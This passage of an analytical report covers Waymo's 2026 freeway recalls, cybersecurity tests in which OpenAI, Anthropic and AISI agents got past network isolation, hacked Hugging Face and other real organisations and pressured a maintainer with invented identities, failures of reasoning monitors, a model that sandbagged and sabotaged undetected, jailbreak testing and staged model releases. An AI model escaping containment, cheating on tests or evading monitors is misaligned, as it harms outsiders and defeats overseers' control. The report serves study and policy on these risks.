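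IIHS also found much less improvement in some cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35% below the human rate in San Francisco and was 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure covers injury crashes over a longer period, so both could be right. A city deciding whether to admit the taxis should ask for both measures.

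The sharper disagreement is over how widely the results apply. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The five cities in the data also get little snow. David Harkey, president of IIHS, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but thinks federal crash reporting is too poor for monitoring a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for a competitor that keeps its mileage private.

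### The freeway closures of 2026

The crash comparison excludes the roads where Waymo had its most visible problems in 2026. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved its handling of known closures, and then lifted the restriction. In May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

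Waymo said the software might have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. It restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return of freeway rides in late July.

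The problem came back in the autumn. A later recall filing, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, lists eight more incidents from 1 October to 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the next three happened on 9 November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
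| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Issued an update on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
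| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | Stopped freeway driving nationwide after California's order |

The dates show whether the November update worked. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered Route 101 on 5 November, a day before the update. This may be a separate incident, or the date may be wrong. If the filing is right, three cars repeated the error within three days after the update.

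That same week, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from operating or testing its cars on the state's freeways. The DMV called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", saying the cars had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The order stands until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

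Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November the company filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other followed a collision at an intersection where a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. On 6 November, Waymo had finished the update for the fault behind the collision (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). On 30 November, it still had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem beyond keeping its cars off freeways.

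### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the November recall. A crash rate doesn't change when a car speeds past a road crew without hitting anyone. Even if all 24 entries in the table had been injury crashes and Waymo had added them to its total, the reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to about 80%.

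Counting errors per mile also hides the problem. Suppose a fleet drives a million freeway miles, meets 40 unusual closures and enters ten of them. It makes one error per 100,000 miles, which sounds rare, but it fails at a quarter of the closures. The failure rate per closure is the one that matters to people working behind the cones, who, unlike the passengers, did not choose to use the taxi.

Shared software can also repeat one mistake across a fleet, as it did with the seven cars in the Bay Area on 18 May.

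Freeways should have been easier than city streets in some ways, and Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that experts are puzzled by the reversal. The recall reports suggest a partial explanation. A car that can't interpret what is ahead can usually stop on a city street, but stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. The software has to weigh that danger against the danger of continuing, and perhaps it misjudged them in May. The flooding defect also involved faster roads and a car that slowed when it should have stopped.

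Closing only the freeways to Waymo's taxis was a proportionate response after two rounds of corrections had failed to end the problem. California left the city service running, so the public keeps the benefit for which there is good evidence. Waymo's defenders reasonably object that human drivers enter closed lanes too, and that if the taxis are also safer on freeways, the ban will put some passengers in more dangerous cars. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that releasing slightly safer cars early would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare its crash rate there with that of human drivers.

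A software update is weak evidence that a fault has been fixed. Waymo updated its cars in November 2025 to keep them from setting off again while a school bus's lights were still flashing, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

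To show that its cars enter fewer than 1% of closures, Waymo would need to test them at about 300 independent closures without a car entering any. Seven cars passing the same cones would count as little more than one test. Engineers could stage many of these closures in simulation and on test tracks, with missing signs, badly spaced cones and police directing traffic by hand. Waymo could then test the cars at real closures with safety drivers, who could brake before a car reached the work crew.

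## Cybersecurity tests that reached real organisations in 2026

In 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real people and organisations. A test can hurt outsiders even when it seems contained in an isolated computer network. Tests on public roads carry a similar risk, which is why Waymo puts safety drivers in its test cars. A cybersecurity test like these is itself a deployment, because the agent has a task, tools and permissions, and can affect people who never agreed to take part.

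Most of these tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Developers use them to find out how much a model could help an attacker, and therefore which safeguards it needs before release. They usually switch off the filters that block hacking, because the filters would hide much of what the model can do. This is reasonable, but it makes the isolation of the test network the main protection for everyone outside it.

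### OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal tests of several models in July. The most active was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents got past the controls that kept them off the internet and shared what they found on an improvised message board. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

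Besides the hacking filters, OpenAI had left out the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that its customers get, and the monitoring of models' written reasoning that it used on most of its internal coding agents. It later found that its production software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. OpenAI needed to switch off the filters to measure hacking skill, but it had much less reason to go without monitoring, which doesn't change what a model can do.

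The choice of tasks also contributed. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some may have no solution, but removing all 198 would weaken the test, because these are the tasks on which a more capable model would show progress. OpenAI could instead check that each task has a solution and give agents credit for stopping when they can't find one, as it now trains them to do.

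Many agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so days of hacking did not raise their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A staff team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
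| 27 June | A security tool flagged activity that staff traced to the message board | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents caused an outage in a shared software service | Security staff closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and let testing resume |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

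The decision to resume in July had the worst consequences. Security staff rebuilt the service without understanding that agents were using it to communicate and get online, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day staff finished the work. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

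Outside investigators have examined only part of this history. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, and reported on their visit in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200 between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to study. The warnings in May and June came before that period, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI to explain why its staff did not act on them.

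### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs used exercises built by Irregular, a security testing company. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to break out of an isolated environment.

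Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had found all three cases by the next day, began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The response was quick, but the earliest case dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. Spot checks would probably have missed the problem too, because someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

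Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident, from January, which the first search missed and the company found only while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of tests and training and found nothing else as serious.

The three models in the July report behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack.

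Irregular's mistake also affected OpenAI. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that one of its models had got online during an Irregular test and exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

### The UK institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Staff also switched off the developers' hacking filters. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. The difference between the models is less certain than the counts suggest, because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and used accounts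 and files that an earlier one had left online.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within the permitted limits. But agents also exceeded those limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

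The test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and AISI's own report that it had found cheating in all its cybersecurity capability tests. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Nobody was watching the runs live. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.

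### Misbehaving models or ordinary security failures

Stokel-Walker interviewed people with differing views for *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasises the human decisions, saying "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised, even though the developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent this. According to Axios, Meta has also reported a case, but METR (2026) found no evidence of one in an initial scan of its own tests.

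In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September because it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

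In these cases, the model justified doing harm on the grounds that it was in a test, which is dangerous if the model is mistaken. Testers usually worry about a different problem, that a model will behave well because it suspects a test.

Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. All three faced the same flawed setup, so the difference must come from the models. The rates may not carry over to real networks, because the newer models attacked only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

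The security reading still explains how the agents reached outsiders. A closed connection would have prevented every incident at Irregular, however reckless the model. Companies also know how to close connections, whereas Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. So companies should fix their test networks first, but they should not assume that this fixes the models.

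Out-Law reports that some commentators take a more cynical view, that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. If so, the stunt also harmed OpenAI, which paused some of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general.

### Safer rules for hazardous tests

The most basic new rule is to verify that the test machine is isolated. Staff can try to reach outside systems from it before a run and again during the run. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal its problem. It has set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual filters. OpenAI is separating its test machines further so that one compromised service can't by itself give an agent internet access. It is also using its models to attack those barriers continuously.

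The UK's AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk tests, then resumed most testing at the start of October. Tighter limits on internet access can make a test less realistic, since real attackers can download what they like. Staff could recover some realism by copying the necessary tools into the isolated network in advance.

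Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends working out beforehand how an agent might misuse its tools, giving it credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions or on a model's built-in safeguards. The tests at Irregular illustrate the problem with instructions, because Claude was told that it was offline but not which systems it could attack.

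OpenAI has adopted a rule that responders to its most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would have helped on 27 June only if OpenAI had classed that alert as one of its most serious, because the staff on call correctly traced the activity to OpenAI's agents and still let the test run.

Monitoring is harder to get right. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all tests and reinforcement learning where they use tools. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, though this may be generous because it had used the incident to improve them. Anthropic tried a similar monitor on its own incidents and found that it would have missed the worst one, because Mythos 5's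 reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours. Testers should therefore also watch what an agent does, especially any contact with an outside address, whatever reasons the agent gives.

### Internal use before release

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the UK's AISI in October 2026, says that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". According to the institute's own incident report, this is because a capable agent in a research setting can exceed its instructions and cause harm there, so harm no longer requires someone to misuse a public product.

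Internal use of a new model is risky because nobody yet knows the model well, it may run without the safeguards that customers get, and it may be working close to the developer's most valuable systems. Developers' staff use new models for weeks or months before any release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

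A check before public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model most responsible for it. Agents had also left their first unauthorised messages during training on 12 May, before the July tests. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded them for getting around broken tools in unintended ways.

The obvious remedy is to require a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. OpenAI has promised stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development and says it wants more evidence of alignment before proceeding with its largest training run. But in its August account, OpenAI did not name a test that a model must pass before internal use.

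The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar step Anthropic had already tried, a 24-hour alignment review before giving that model wider internal use as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored use. A day is very little time for such a review, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and the longest could have outlasted it.

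Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict these incidents either. The company has since added a faulty capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution, which should catch a repeat of this failure. It would also have to decide what result counts as a pass, because its newer models still took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of simulated runs. Until a developer can set such a standard and trust the test behind it, a new model should start internal use with few permissions and no open internet access. Staff should give it more access only as they monitor its work and find reason to do so.

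## Models released first to selected users

A developer can apply the same caution outside the company by giving a new model to a few selected customers before anyone else. It can then add users gradually, as Waymo adds roads to its service. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to organisations that would use it to find and fix security flaws.

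OpenAI set an early precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use for spam and fake news. It released a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had already published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI couldn't take back GPT-2's files after giving them out, whereas customers could use Mythos Preview only through Anthropic and large cloud companies, so Anthropic could cut off access at any time.

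### What the tests of Mythos Preview showed

To break into a system, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. Earlier Claude models could find flaws but rarely exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, which its developers had since patched. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits.

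The researchers also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash they could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets, which means it gained complete control over what each program did next.

Since Mythos Preview might reproduce known flaws from its training data, Carlini and colleagues also asked it to find unreported ones. They put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph, telling it to look for a vulnerability. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Separate copies of it then each examined a different file, starting with the highest ranked, and another copy checked their reports.

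In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, this method found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The whole search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is the better guide to what an attacker would pay.

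Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Contractors initially reviewed 198 of its reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, covers a larger review of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were that serious. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws that the model had rated high or critical in open-source software would be that serious.

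The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provides more independent evidence. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

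### Who got access and what they found

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at writing exploits as a main reason for restricting access to it. Anthropic expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but feared that attackers would benefit first if developers released them carelessly. Anthropic also had no safeguards that could reliably stop misuse.

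Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to look for flaws in their own and open-source software, test compiled programs without the source code, and stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

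| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Existing Mythos Preview users |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public |
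| 6 October | Several models, including Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |

By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Repairs to open-source software were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The number of patched flaws should have risen later, since Anthropic normally allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, but many maintainers are volunteers who don't have more time to fix flaws just because they are found faster.

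### The evidence for a public release

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that the company had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were strong enough and released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but adds classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some in which the request was harmless.

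Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of blocked behaviour, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. If successes came at random, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one every 330 hours or so, which is about a week's work for ten people working full time. The UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. That progress should have worried Anthropic more than the bounty result reassured it, because determined attackers would have far longer than the institute did.

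Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to work forever. It also required customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that staff could investigate attacks spread over many requests. This requirement makes the decision more reasonable, but it means the company was relying partly on catching people after they had got past the classifiers.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

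Anthropic tested other models on the same material, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If this is right, the Amazon team got past a safeguard without gaining any dangerous new ability, and withdrawing the model from everyone was disproportionate. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have seen only one side of the argument.

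Fable 5 returned after 19 days with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is correct. If a scale like this had existed in June, the company and the government could have argued over specific criteria.

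### A voluntary system on paper

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The public might have to wait longer than 30 days, since the partners would get the models first.

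The order rules out using this framework to create a compulsory licence. But the government used its separate export control powers against Anthropic, so this limit did not protect the company.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes a similar case that month, in which OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, first released GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approval process "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. A developer can legally decline to join the framework, but after June it has good reason to think that declining could keep it from launching a product.

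*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that, according to a White House official, agencies had finished the framework by its deadline. The administration reportedly chose not to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes more specific criticisms. The NSA director helps set the threshold for a covered model and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The tests may need to stay secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train for them. But these are poor reasons to hide the criteria for choosing partners,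 who get a commercial advantage as well as a better defence.

In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first. The headline material of Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) explains the request with the phrase "Because they're American companies".

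Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites Politico. In October the administration reversed its request, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Letting US agencies go first would be defensible if they needed only a few days to protect government systems. Keeping the institute out until release would waste some of the best available testers, including those who had made progress against Fable 5's safeguards.

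### The broad release of GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly, although it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The evidence for the rating was strong but not uniform. Astra scored 100% on one public exploit-writing test, but OpenAI thought memorization partly explained the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI built a newer version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges, compared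 with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks and to refuse more kinds of request from users the company had flagged as high risk. It also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, to catch harmful actions the model might take on its own. Inside the company, it encrypted saved copies of the model and required new models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. OpenAI had not mentioned this check in its August account of the Hugging Face incident.

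Critics pointed out that OpenAI was relying on monitoring just as its model became harder to monitor. Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught. Critics also noted that people could still jailbreak Astra by persisting over many turns, although it resisted better than Sol did.

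OpenAI answers that Astra evaded monitors mainly when testers told it to, and that it broke fewer security rules than Sol overall. The criticism is more serious for harm that Astra might cause on its own initiative than for misuse by a criminal, because a criminal has to send requests and run code, which a monitor can check even if the model's reasoning is uninformative. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had tested Astra before release and asked for no changes, but this is weak reassurance without published criteria.

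By September, the two companies' approaches were closer than the names "restricted" and "broad" suggest. Each sold the public a version of a powerful model with safeguards and ran a programme for security professionals. The clearest difference is that Anthropic let defenders use its model for two months before offering it to the public.

### Whether the restriction was worth it

The two months gave defenders time to repair flaws. Mozilla, for example, repaired 271 in Firefox, so users who updated were no longer exposed to them. Open-source software benefited less, at least by late May, when maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Fable 5 also came out 63 days after Project Glasswing began, while Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days. The early access would probably have achieved more if Anthropic had spent more on repairs. Partners could use their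 credits to write patches, but only $4 million went to open-source groups, compared with $100 million for using the model.

Rivals also limit how long a restriction can help. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI gave Astra its "Critical" rating after only three months. The restriction is still useful, since a flaw fixed in May stays fixed when a rival releases its model in September. But a developer should judge the delay by how many users have installed fixes, and should not expect it to keep attackers from getting the ability for long.

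The restricted release produced good evidence about how well Mythos Preview finds flaws in real software, but much less about whether Fable 5 would be safe in public. The partners were professional defenders with little reason to misuse the model, and they were not using the classifiers that the public release would depend on. A better intermediate step would have been to give the version with classifiers to a few thousand ordinary customers and reward them for reporting ways around the safeguards.

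Access was also unequal. Large companies got the model first, while small hospitals and volunteer programmers had to hope that their suppliers were among them. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools. It was reasonable to start with software that many others depend on, because one repair can protect millions of people. For most of the partners added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But this reasoning doesn't justify favouring a company for its size or its relations with the government.

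Anthropic had to keep some details secret, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It published cryptographic hashes (short codes calculated from a document) for some of the flaws it could not yet describe. When it later releases a document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the document existed in April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing a discovery afterwards, but readers still can't judge how serious a flaw is until they see the details.

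Reversing the release was technically easy, since Anthropic switched off both models on the evening it received the order. But it disrupted customers who had built work around Fable 5, so it is better to reverse a release while it has 50 users than when it has millions. Cutting off access also can't undo an exploit that someone has already written. Limiting who can use a model doesn't protect outsiders from the developer's own tests, in which Mythos 5 attacked real organisations.

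### How independent the outside evaluators are

Outside evaluators now get considerable access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has testing agreements with five leading developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three of these agreements in May. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic has also promised the government early access to its safeguards, so that testers can try to get past them.

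Developers still decide most of the terms of outside testing. The UK institute could test Mythos Preview in long simulated attacks but had only a brief period with Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. Evaluators have a reason to be tactful, because a company can leave them out of its next launch. Companies can also choose which findings to publicise. For example, CAISI's judgement that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" comes from Anthropic's announcement.

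Government evaluators don't depend on fees from developers, but they answer to governments that have their own interests. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also imposed the export controls on Anthropic. Anthropic has offered to supply computing power and staff for government tests, which would make the tests more thorough but also more dependent on the company.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money, and many already have secure facilities and staff with the necessary skills. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would have a second set of experts, outside the NSA, assess models against the NSA's threshold, but it would not by itself let the public see the results. Evaluators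 would also need the right to publish their findings, with only the dangerous details removed, even if the developer or the government disliked them.

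## Uses that laws and developers restrict

Laws and developers' policies limit what people may use a model for, and some require tests before a use can begin. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. Its first amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

### How the EU AI Act sorts uses

The Act bans a few uses outright. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use it to predict, from a personality profile alone, that someone will commit a crime. The 2026 amendments added bans, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* mentions one on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

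High-risk uses, one tier below the banned ones, are legal but carry duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that an outside body must already check, such as a lift, or because its use appears in Annex III. That list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. It names particular uses within each area, so it includes software that marks exams but not software that books classrooms. Some entries have exceptions, such as the one for credit scoring, which exempts a bank's fraud detector.

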